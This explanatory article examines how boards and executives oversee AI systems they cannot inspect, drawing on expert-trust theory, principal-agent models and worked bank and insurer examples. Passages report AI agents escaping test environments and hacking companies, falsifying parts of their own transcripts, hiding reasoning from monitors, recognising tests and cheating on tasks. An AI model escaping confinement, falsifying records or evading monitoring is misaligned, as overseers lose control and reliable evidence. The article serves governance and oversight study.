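# How boards and executives oversee AI systems they cannot inspect

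## What boards decide about AI, and why they cannot look inside it

Board oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of corporate governance in which a company's directors approve the AI systems the company builds or buys, monitor how they perform, and stop them when necessary. AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train advanced general-purpose models and decide whether to release them. Far more companies, including banks, insurers and hospitals, buy access to those models or to products that other firms have built on them. At both kinds of company, the people who approve AI systems are accountable for the results, but they usually cannot inspect the systems, in the sense of examining their inner workings well enough to predict and explain what they will do.

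### What the board does and what executives do

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves major decisions and oversees management. Executives run the company day to day and report to the board. Many countries use the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, as a model. Under these principles, the board's tasks include guiding strategy, overseeing large spending, replacing the chief executive when necessary, and deciding how much risk the company will accept and of which kinds. Some countries seat executives and outside directors on a single board. Others have a supervisory board with no executives and a separate management board made up entirely of executives.

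A large AI system can be a major expense, a change of strategy and a new source of risk at once, so it falls under several of the board's responsibilities. But executives find the system, negotiate for it and run it. The board sees a proposal and, later, a few lines in a quarterly report. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, describes this as normal for directors, who serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on the information that others present to them.

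The OECD wants directors to act "on a fully informed basis", by which it means they should satisfy themselves that the company's key information and compliance systems are fundamentally sound. This is less demanding for a part-time director than the phrase suggests. Directors can rely partly on internal audit, a team within the company that checks its controls independently of the people who run them and reports to the board.

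Boards already rely on second-hand knowledge. An airline's directors cannot inspect a jet engine, but the engine's makers can. When a blade cracks, the makers can usually find out why and tell the airline's engineers, who tell the executives, who tell the board. With a large AI model, no one in that chain, including the model's developers, can give a full explanation.

AI is also part of the chain that informs the board. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, writes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies now use AI to monitor compliance, screen transactions and filter internal complaints. A board may then rely on one system it cannot inspect to learn whether another is going wrong.

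### Where an AI system needs approval

Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to handle claims for damaged cars. Somebody has to approve the purchase when the company has seen the price and the sales presentation but knows little about how the system will behave on its own claims. (A developer faces a similar decision about whether to train a model, which commits a great deal of money before there is a finished model to test.) The insurer then starts using the system, perhaps in one region, with a clerk confirming each recommendation. If that goes well, executives will propose using it in more regions and for other kinds of claim. A system that handles cracked windscreens well may still handle flood damage badly, so the evidence behind the first approval may not justify the second.

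Giving the system more autonomy is a separate step, and a board can easily miss it. The insurer, for example, lets the system pay or refuse claims without the clerk. This may require only a change of permissions, with no new contract or budget, yet it alters the risk more than the purchase did.

The remaining decision is whether to withdraw a system. That requires someone with the authority to order it and another way to get the work done, which is missing if the clerks have left. Even AI developers are less clear about withdrawal than about approval, at least in public. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* covers an analysis of who holds which powers over models that developers use internally. The analysis found a named role that can approve temporary use before an audit has finished, but no publicly named role that would end that use.

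Not all of these steps will or should reach the board. A department head can buy a transcription tool, for example. The board can decide in advance which steps must be brought to it, but if its rule is based only on purchase price, the change in autonomy will go ahead without board review.

### Four obstacles to inspection

People often call AI a "black box". The phrase covers four different problems, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

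Nobody can yet fully explain how a large AI model works. Its answers come from an enormous set of numbers that a training process adjusted until the model performed well, not from rules written by engineers. Anyone who inspects the model sees only those numbers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research into model internals, says of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

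Interpretability research studies how AI models work internally. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team sought a full understanding of models by breaking them into components and describing how those components together produce behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted its priorities towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already builds monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them dependable enough for a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

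One of the newer tools for looking inside a model can help an investigator, but its output is far from an explanation that a director could sign off on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal numbers into a description in ordinary language. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals. This does not directly reward a description for being true. The descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they pointed to cases in which the model took its situation for a test but did not write that it had. The researchers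 then checked these findings by independent methods.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it. This is an easier source of evidence than looking inside the model, but it may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) similarly described Astra as performing better and being more skilled at avoiding monitoring.

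Existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its report *Loss of Oversight*. The report, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on the research literature and 25 interviews with experts. The summary adds that these techniques depend on properties that later systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text. It counts more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the relevant properties. So when executives tell a board that they can monitor a system, the assurance covers the present version and needs renewing for the next one.

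Boards also lack information that suppliers have but do not share. A company that buys an AI system seldom sees the training data or the full test results, only what the supplier publishes or agrees to hand over. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside world cannot see what goes on inside AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of the company's long public reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A large customer can bargain for more information, and a regulator can demand it. Walker and Fallon Smith, a company director and the founder of an AI firm, cite a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which 75% already used AI and 46% only partially understood the systems they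 had deployed. The 46% figure is two years old and does not separate what suppliers withheld from what the firms failed to work out.

The people who must decide about a system may also be unable to read the evidence about it, even when there are plenty of test reports and error logs. Many directors say in surveys that they know little about AI. Training and recruitment can help. On Matera's reading, directors do not have to understand a model's internal mechanics to meet their duty of oversight, which is the legal duty to set up a reporting system in good faith and act on its warnings.

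The number of decisions would be an obstacle even without the others. If the insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day and a clerk needs five minutes to review one, reviewing them all would take about 830 hours of work daily, or more than a hundred clerks, whom the insurer bought the system to avoid employing. Companies therefore choose points at which a person must step in, which practitioners call having a "human in the loop". Walker and Fallon Smith suggest that boards ask how many decisions the system makes each day, how many of those a person reviews, and what happens when there are more cases than reviewers can handle. They accept "continuous monitoring" as an answer only if it comes with specific triggers for intervention.

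A buyer usually faces all four obstacles. A developer's board avoids most of the supplier's secrecy because the company is the supplier, but it still faces the scientific problem, with newer models and higher stakes. Appointing a computer scientist will help the board ask better questions but won't solve the scientific problem, because computer scientists don't have the explanation either.

### What leaders use in place of inspection

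Oversight usually starts with tests. The supplier or the buyer runs the system on cases with known answers, or tries to provoke bad behaviour, and executives report the results to the board. AISI reports that the most advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and models may behave differently when they do.

Once a system is in use, it builds up a record of error rates, complaints and decisions that a person later overturned. Walker and Fallon Smith recommend that directors ask when the figures last showed a problem and how the organisation found out. This is a good question because a record with no problems may only mean that nobody was looking. Any such record also describes past conditions, and customers change, fraudsters adapt and performance drifts. Matera notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a fall in the number of alerts from a monitoring system can be as worrying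 as a rise.

Independent review brings in people with no stake in the approval. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, and it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before that model's release in June. Reviewers can examine only what the company is able and willing to show them. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days on site investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their evidence was mainly about 1,300 transcripts in the agents' own words, and that METR found agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators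 could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Anthropic now plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would address a company's willingness to share evidence, but it would not recover evidence that no longer exists.

A company can also restrict what the system is able to do. The insurer might cap each automatic payment at a small sum and keep the system away from medical files. This appeals to boards because a cap works whether or not anyone understands the model. But a board can't safely assume that restrictions on capable agents will hold. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several failures from 2026 besides the one at OpenAI, including a case in which Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment run by another firm and hacked multiple companies. It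 is much easier to enforce a payment limit in a separate accounting program than to confine an agent that can write and run code. Experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed on whether watching and blocking a system's actions will be enough to prevent harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Gradual release lets the insurer decide in stages. It starts by giving the system one claim in a hundred, compares the results with those of its clerks, and expands the system's use only if the results hold up. Otherwise it stops using the system, though this does not undo what the system has already done. The insurer can still pay a wrongly refused claim late, but it cannot make leaked records private again.

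Tests, records and reviews give a board reasons to believe that a system will behave well. Restrictions and gradual release limit the harm if it doesn't, so a board with weak evidence has reason to rely on them. Executives will object, often fairly, that a very tightly restricted system does not earn back what it cost. Much of the argument over an approval is about how far the evidence justifies easing the restrictions.

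### The open questions and the evidence on them

Directors and executives in this position face four questions. How can they approve and oversee a system they cannot inspect? Which decisions should an organisation or a law reserve for people? What happens to these decisions when a customer, regulator, investor, owner or competitor sets the deadline? What can external advisers, who have no vote on the board, contribute without deep technical knowledge?

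The evidence is uneven. Theoretical work can explain when a layperson has grounds to trust an expert, but it doesn't show that boards act on those grounds. Court rulings and regulations establish what leaders must do by law, which may differ from what prevents harm. Surveys and company filings contain what directors and companies report about themselves. In experiments, researchers observe behaviour directly, but seldom the behaviour of directors. Companies' internal rules and records show who has the power to stop a system, and less often whether anyone would dare to use it. Statistics can link deadlines to worse outcomes without establishing the cause. Case reports provide detail that statistics lack, but the cases are usually ones that someone thought striking enough to report.

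## Theory: how a non-expert can judge what experts say

Suppose a bank's executives want an AI agent to decide on hardship requests, in which borrowers who have lost a job or fallen ill ask to pay less for a while. A family that is wrongly refused can lose its home, and granting every request would soon cost the bank a great deal. The directors have to decide whether to allow the agent. They cannot inspect it, so they will rely on the executives, the supplier and perhaps an external adviser, who have all studied it. These people may disagree, and each knows more about the subject than the directors do.

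### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word if the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, lacks the ability to do it, or cannot understand the expert's reasons. For example, a director might know that an adviser spent three months testing the agent, had full access to the bank's records, and has done this kind of work before. Hardwig says that such facts about an expert add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

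Hardwig also argues that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even experts rely on one another, as in his example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it came about. A layperson can raise objections, but only people with the expertise can judge whether an objection succeeds. This is awkward for directors, who are supposed to object. Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these grounds matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument directly.

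Hardwig argues that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Whether the chain for the bank's agent does depends on what the executives ask the board to believe. If they say the agent understands hardship, nobody has the evidence, because nobody can fully explain why it refuses a particular borrower. If they say it agreed with experienced staff on 940 of 1,000 old requests, somebody ran that comparison and has the results. Directors can reasonably trust the second kind of claim, and they can ask executives to restate the first kind as a result that somebody has measured.

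Hardwig offers little guidance when the best experts disagree. The layperson must then suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose on some basis that isn't rational. A board can postpone its decision, but meanwhile the bank keeps handling requests by its present method, which also has faults.

### What directors can learn from an argument

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) takes up the case that Hardwig left open and asks whether someone can have grounds for believing one expert over another while remaining a novice. He considers five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts' expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

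An expert's argument usually mixes statements that a novice can check, which Goldman calls exoteric, with esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. For example, a bank director can check the statement "The supplier tested the agent only on requests written in English" but not "The model's internal activity shows no sign of deception." Most of the premises an expert's argument depends on are esoteric. Novices also have trouble judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

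Non-experts can still learn from the exchange between experts. If one adviser answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. Quick and polished answers are a much weaker sign, since well-coached witnesses and good salespeople give them too. Researchers have since run experiments on how well non-experts pick the better of two expert arguments.

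AI developers now sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of one from Google DeepMind. The reviewers found that the company had identified important objections to its own argument but left them unresolved, and that it had not assessed how much confidence each claim needed. A director could spot either gap without following the technical content. The reviewers recommend asking the developer which parts of its case are weakest, ideally after forming one's own view. A bank's board could ask its adviser the same question.

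A director can check that the agent passed 98% of its tests by asking to see the results. But what that figure shows about how the agent will handle real borrowers depends on whether the agent recognised that it was being tested, a problem that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls evaluation awareness. The meaning of an exoteric figure can therefore depend on an esoteric premise, one that only experts can assess, and directors need to ask the adviser about that premise separately.

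### How much an approval is worth

Agreement among experts is the easiest source to quantify. Suppose the bank's directors start with a probability of 0.7 that the agent is acceptable. They consult an adviser who approves 90% of acceptable systems and 30% of unacceptable ones, and the adviser approves the agent.

Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 700 would be acceptable, and the adviser would approve 630 of them. The adviser would also approve 90 of the 300 unacceptable ones. So 630 of the 720 approved systems, or 87.5%, would be acceptable. The board began with odds of 7 to 3 that the system was acceptable. An approval is three times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unacceptable one (0.9 divided by 0.3), so it raises the odds to 7 to 1. A second approval, from an adviser who has the same error rates and judges independently, would triple the odds again, to 21 to 1.

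| What the board hears | Probability that the agent is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 |
| One approval | 0.875 |
| A second approval, reached independently | about 0.955 |
| A second approval that repeats the first | 0.875 |
| A second approval from someone who copies the first adviser half the time | about 0.91 |
| One approval and one independent refusal | 0.50 |

These advisers rarely refuse an acceptable system, so a refusal carries more weight than an approval. The split vote in the last row therefore leaves the board below 0.7, which may surprise directors who expect one vote each way to cancel out.

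A second adviser's approval adds no evidence if it only repeats the first's, as Goldman proves in general terms. It is evidence for the system only if, once the first adviser has approved, the second is more likely to approve an acceptable system than an unacceptable one. An adviser who always follows the first will approve in both cases, so the second approval doesn't change the odds that the system is acceptable. The same is true of an adviser who follows the first 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for acceptable and unacceptable systems. Goldman therefore argues that novices shouldn't simply count how many experts agree. A small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a large group who take their opinions from one leader.

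*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might add something if, for example, the second adviser is a specialist who read four reports on the agent and chose to endorse this one, because that choice reflects a judgement about who is reliable. An adviser who received a single report and passed on its conclusion has made no such judgement. The board should therefore find out how an adviser arrived at a second opinion before giving it any weight.

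Goldman accepts two ways for a second adviser to come to agree with the first. The second adviser can reach a conclusion separately, say by testing the agent on a fresh set of requests. Or the adviser can look for flaws in the first report that its author missed, and agree only after finding none, which is close to what bank supervisors call effective challenge. An advisory panel whose members have all read the same briefing from management may have done neither.

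A bank might also have several AI models review the agent's decisions, since this costs little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges provides roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On two of the three sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel.

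That task is very different from judging hardship requests, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Newer models' errors may not be more independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found overlapping errors between two kinds of AI judge, and the overlap persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier models.

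Whether a 0.875 probability that the system is good is enough depends on the stakes. At those odds, 7 to 1, the board should approve the system if the loss from a bad one would be less than seven times the gain from a good one. After a second independent approval, it can accept a loss of up to 21 times the gain.

The weak point in this reasoning is that nobody has measured how often advisers approve unacceptable AI agents. If the true rate for this adviser were 60% instead of 30%, one approval would raise the board's probability that the agent is acceptable from 0.7 to only 0.78. Directors can't get the rate from theory, but this difference shows why they should ask for it. An adviser who has never refused a system may have seen only good ones, or may approve everything.

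### Who vouches for the adviser, and who pays

Directors can ask third parties about an adviser or check the adviser's qualifications. Goldman counts both as a form of agreement, because a body that certifies someone vouches that they have mastered the methods and facts the profession accepts. This works for an accountant or a surgeon, but for advanced AI systems the profession is still forming. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the standards for third-party assessment nascent and report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

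They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, which would include the company behind the bank's agent. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it or its users change. A certificate is therefore of limited use to a director who doesn't know which version the auditor examined, when, and at what level.

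A novice can more easily discover the adviser's interests, and Goldman gives an example of their effect. In 1999, Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that the money distorted anyone's judgement. But a reader who knew only who had paid for the research would still have good reason to give less weight to a favourable report funded by a company.

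A supplier can mislead a board by choosing which advice to show it, even when every adviser is honest. Suppose the supplier consults three independent advisers, each with the error rates in the bank example, and shows the board one approval if it gets any. An unacceptable system has about a 66% chance of getting at least one approval, so the approval raises the probability that the system is acceptable to only about 0.78, compared with 0.875 if the supplier had consulted a single adviser. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, alternatives to having the audited company pay, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The bank's directors can get some of the same protection by choosing the adviser themselves and asking who else has reviewed the agent.

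Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may overstate their results to outsiders, and if they all do so, a novice won't detect the bias by consulting more of them. Experts on AI may be biased in different directions. Developers employ or fund many of the people who know most about advanced models, while some critics' funding depends on the risks seeming large. The bank executives who proposed the agent will probably look good if it goes ahead.

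### Track records

Goldman suggests that an expert's past record may be a novice's best source of evidence. A novice can check some of that record without the expert's knowledge, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can judge later (exoteric). In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, when guesses would probably be wrong, must have knowledge that the novice lacks.

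For the bank, this means getting predictions in writing before the agent starts work. The adviser might predict that the agent will wrongly refuse fewer than 2% of eligible borrowers. Six months later, experienced staff re-examine a sample of refusals, and the directors compare the result with the prediction. The bank has to look for these errors because a wrongly refused borrower may give up without complaining. When the adviser makes a first prediction about a new agent, the adviser's only record is on older systems, which may have behaved differently.

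OpenAI researchers have begun to build a record of forecasts checked against outcomes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they took the opening parts of past user conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in those replies as forecasts, then measured the same rates in real traffic after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by half or more, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a more traditional set of difficult test prompts.

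For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did only about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecast for one way of cheating on tasks was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. A director should hope to hear this kind of admission from an expert. But a novice can't check this record nearly as easily as an eclipse prediction. An AI model did the counting on OpenAI's private data, so an outsider who accepts the 92% is taking OpenAI's word for it.

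If an expert has repeatedly been right in ways a novice could check, the novice has grounds to trust the people that expert trained or recommends, which also makes credentials and agreement among experts more useful. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed, since novices will often lack the track records they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgement in this way. A board has an advantage over the jurors and patients in the philosophers' examples because it can order tests, commission a second opinion and wait for results.

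### When management knows more than the board

The experts a board hears from most are its own executives, who want it to approve their proposals. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this relationship, using a board and its management as its first example. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information. A board that knows little will approve what management proposes because it fears that its own choice would be worse.

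In the model, the board becomes well informed with probability E and management with probability e. The board's preferred option is worth B to it, and a is the chance that management's choice also suits the board. An informed board picks its own favourite and gets B. If only management is informed, the board accepts its proposal, which suits the board with probability a. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of the board's own inquiries, its expected benefit is

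EB + (1 − E)eaB

With B = 1, E = 0.1, e = 0.8 and a = 0.6, this comes to 0.1 + 0.432, or 0.532. Most of the benefit comes from approving proposals that the board has not worked through for itself. If the directors study harder and raise E to 0.2, the total rises to 0.584. If they instead raise a to 0.8, perhaps by scrapping a bonus paid for each clerk the agent replaces, it rises to 0.676. These figures are illustrative, and changing what executives want may be much harder than reading more reports. But they show that a board with little technical knowledge can improve its results by changing what executives want, as well as by improving its own understanding.

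The 0.584 is also too high, because the calculation holds management's effort constant. Executives gain from informing themselves only when the board doesn't overrule them, so their reward for effort is proportional to 1 − E. When E rises from 0.1 to 0.2, that reward falls by a ninth. If effort fell in proportion, e would drop to about 0.71 and the board would get 0.541, which is hardly better than before. If e fell below about 0.69, checking more closely would leave the board worse off.

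This is an argument against second-guessing management's choices, not against all checking. Aghion and Tirole note that closer monitoring makes people behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. So the bank's directors can check whether executives ran the promised tests without discouraging anyone from preparing a good proposal. But if the directors redesign every proposal, executives will reasonably put less work into the next one.

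The model also explains why executives might keep a board uninformed without lying to it. They often have background information that would make the board's own inquiries easier. Suppose an informed board chooses its own favourite project, which suits management with probability 0.6. If the board stays uninformed, management gets its way whenever it is informed itself, which happens with probability 0.8. Executives therefore do better by keeping quiet, and directors who want the background will have to ask for it. Time pressure also helps management. In a version of the model where the board investigates only after it receives a proposal, it investigates less thoroughly when it has less time. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that an executive whose project doesn't suit the board might gain by submitting it late.

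The same split between formal and real authority can arise between staff and an AI system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. At the bank, a clerk who confirms whatever the agent recommends would be an example. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask who should decide when the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants but a person has to make an effort to learn about the case. An organisation that needs that effort is more likely to let the person decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI frequently decides. Staff who telephone borrowers learn things that aren't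 yet in the file, such as a new job starting next month, and they may stop telephoning once the agent's ruling settles the case. A test on old files would miss this loss, because those files already contain what the staff found out.

All of these results give the direction of an effect but not its size. Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but anyone using this count has to correct for proposals that nobody made because they were bound to fail. A board that never rejects anything may be passive, or its executives may know what it would reject and not propose it.

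### When a rare error is ruinous

The advice to follow an informed management assumes that a proposal that doesn't suit the board won't cause large losses. In the basic model, such a proposal brings the board little or nothing, so accepting management's proposals is better on average than doing nothing. This assumption is plausible for an ordinary investment, but much less so for an AI agent that could wrongly refuse thousands of borrowers before anybody noticed.

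Suppose that 60% of management's proposals bring the board a gain of 1, 39% bring nothing, and 1% lose it 100. The average proposal is then worth 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. Suppose also that the board has a 10% chance of finding an option that gains 1 by itself, and that when it finds none, management has an 80% chance of having a proposal. A board that approves the proposals it can't judge expects to lose 0.188, while a board that refuses them expects to gain 0.1. At these odds, approving them benefits the board only if a disaster's loss is less than 60 times the usual gain, and no theoretical model can establish whether a particular company's worst case would be 40 times that gain or 400.

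Aghion and Tirole deal with this possibility in a footnote. If one of the options would cause a loss, an uninformed board can still use its formal authority by approving a proposal only after management has disclosed information that rules out the loss. The information must be what they call hard, meaning that the board can verify it, so an executive's assurance that the agent is safe would not be enough.

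Hard information about rare errors takes a lot of testing to obtain. If the agent handles 300 test requests without a serious mistake, the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a mistake, and the requests would have to resemble those the agent will handle in use. As with the insurer's payment cap, the board may find it easier to limit the loss from mistakes than to measure how often they happen. It could let the agent grant relief up to a fixed amount and send every proposed refusal to an employee who decides the case afresh. A fault would then mostly cost the bank money, within a limit set by the directors, and they could go back to relying on a well-informed management.

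## Which decisions should stay with people: arguments, rules and opinion

A reserved decision is one that an organisation or a law keeps for people. For example, a bank might let an AI agent grant hardship relief but send every refusal to an employee. Limiting losses is one reason to reserve a decision. Writers on computing have offered other reasons since 1960, and these don't all support reserving the same decisions.

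### Speed, judgement and accountability

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) drew on checkers programs that could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He accepted that people may eventually understand anything a machine does, but worried that they may understand it long after the machine has finished, too late for criticism to prevent anything.

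An off switch doesn't solve this if the operator learns too late that it should be used. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the brain gets no signals about where the legs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can halt it on any day, but still goes bankrupt after learning six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. Wiener concludes that if people cannot step in before the action is complete, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. For example, an agent told to minimise the cost of hardship relief could do so by refusing everyone.

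If the bank's agent decides r requests a day, gets a share e of them wrong, and the bank takes T days to notice, the agent makes r × e × T wrong decisions in that time. With 400 requests a day, a 1% error rate and a quarterly report (T = 90), that is 360 wrong decisions. A weekly check would cut this to 28, if staff re-examine enough cases to catch a fault this rare.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought computers ought not to do some tasks even if they could. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding, a calculation that engineers can program, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like compassion, according to SSRC's summary. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, a question Weizenbaum called obscene. Weizenbaum wrote that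 however intelligent computers became, their intelligence would be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", in a passage quoted by Today in Science History. He particularly objected to replacing people in roles that call for respect, understanding and love, and to applications with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee.

Weizenbaum's argument doesn't rest on computers making mistakes, so better models don't refute it. But it offers no way to test whether computers' alienness matters. It also assumes that the human alternative involves judgement, but a clerk who works through a checklist in four minutes is calculating too, in Weizenbaum's sense. Weizenbaum might have agreed, since *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had only amplified older pressures towards a mechanistic image of people.

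The best-known statement on the subject is a training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and adds that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025) investigated its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A Twitter user appears to have been the first to share it online, in February 2017, after someone found it among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, but branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but its date and origin rest on one person's account, and it isn't evidence of IBM's policy at the time.

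The slide's conclusion also depends on the assumption that nobody else can answer for what the computer decides, but usually somebody can. A carmaker, for example, compensates customers for faulty brakes without anyone needing to hold the brakes accountable. The slide gives a company good reason to name a person who answers for each system, but that requires less than having people make every decision.

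### The harm done by keeping a worse decision-maker

Reserving a decision for people can also cause harm if they make it badly. Suppose 10,000 eligible borrowers apply for hardship relief each year, and staff wrongly refuse 5% of them while an AI agent would wrongly refuse 2%. Keeping the decision with staff then denies relief to 300 more borrowers a year. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) attributes a general form of this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. They think it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to hand over control once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Proponents give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer.

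Much depends on the word "demonstrably", because an average can hide who bears the errors. The agent's 200 wrong refusals might all fall on self-employed borrowers because one flaw repeats, while the 500 by staff are scattered, and a borrower refused by one clerk might be approved by another. Companies can also do better by combining the two, provided employees really decide afresh on everyone the agent proposes to refuse. If they approve half of the applicants it got wrong, the rate of wrong refusals falls to 1%, which is lower than either could achieve alone.

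Given this argument, anyone who wants to reserve a decision for people should still be able to say what a person adds, whether that is accuracy, a chance to stop in time, or something the borrower values apart from the result.

### Five criteria, and where each one fails

These arguments suggest five criteria for reserving a decision for people: whether it could cause irreversible harm, whether errors would be detected late, whether someone must answer for the outcome, whether the person affected has a claim to a human judgement, and whether the decision controls the system's own limits.

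The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to leave a decision to a person only where there is time to think and the person is likely to do better. An airbag cannot be put back once it goes off, but nobody wants the driver to approve it, because it has to go off in milliseconds and waiting can also do permanent damage. Often the criterion applies to just one of the possible outcomes, as with the bank's refusals. A mistaken grant only costs money, but after a mistaken refusal the bank may sell a house that it can't return.

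Wiener worried that people would notice errors too late. The test is whether the company can find and correct an error before the harm becomes permanent. The bank's agent passes if the bank finds wrong refusals within 30 days and no borrower loses a home in under 90. A company can help a system pass by checking samples of its decisions more often or by making it wait before acting. Having a person approve each decision does little if that person wouldn't recognise the error either.

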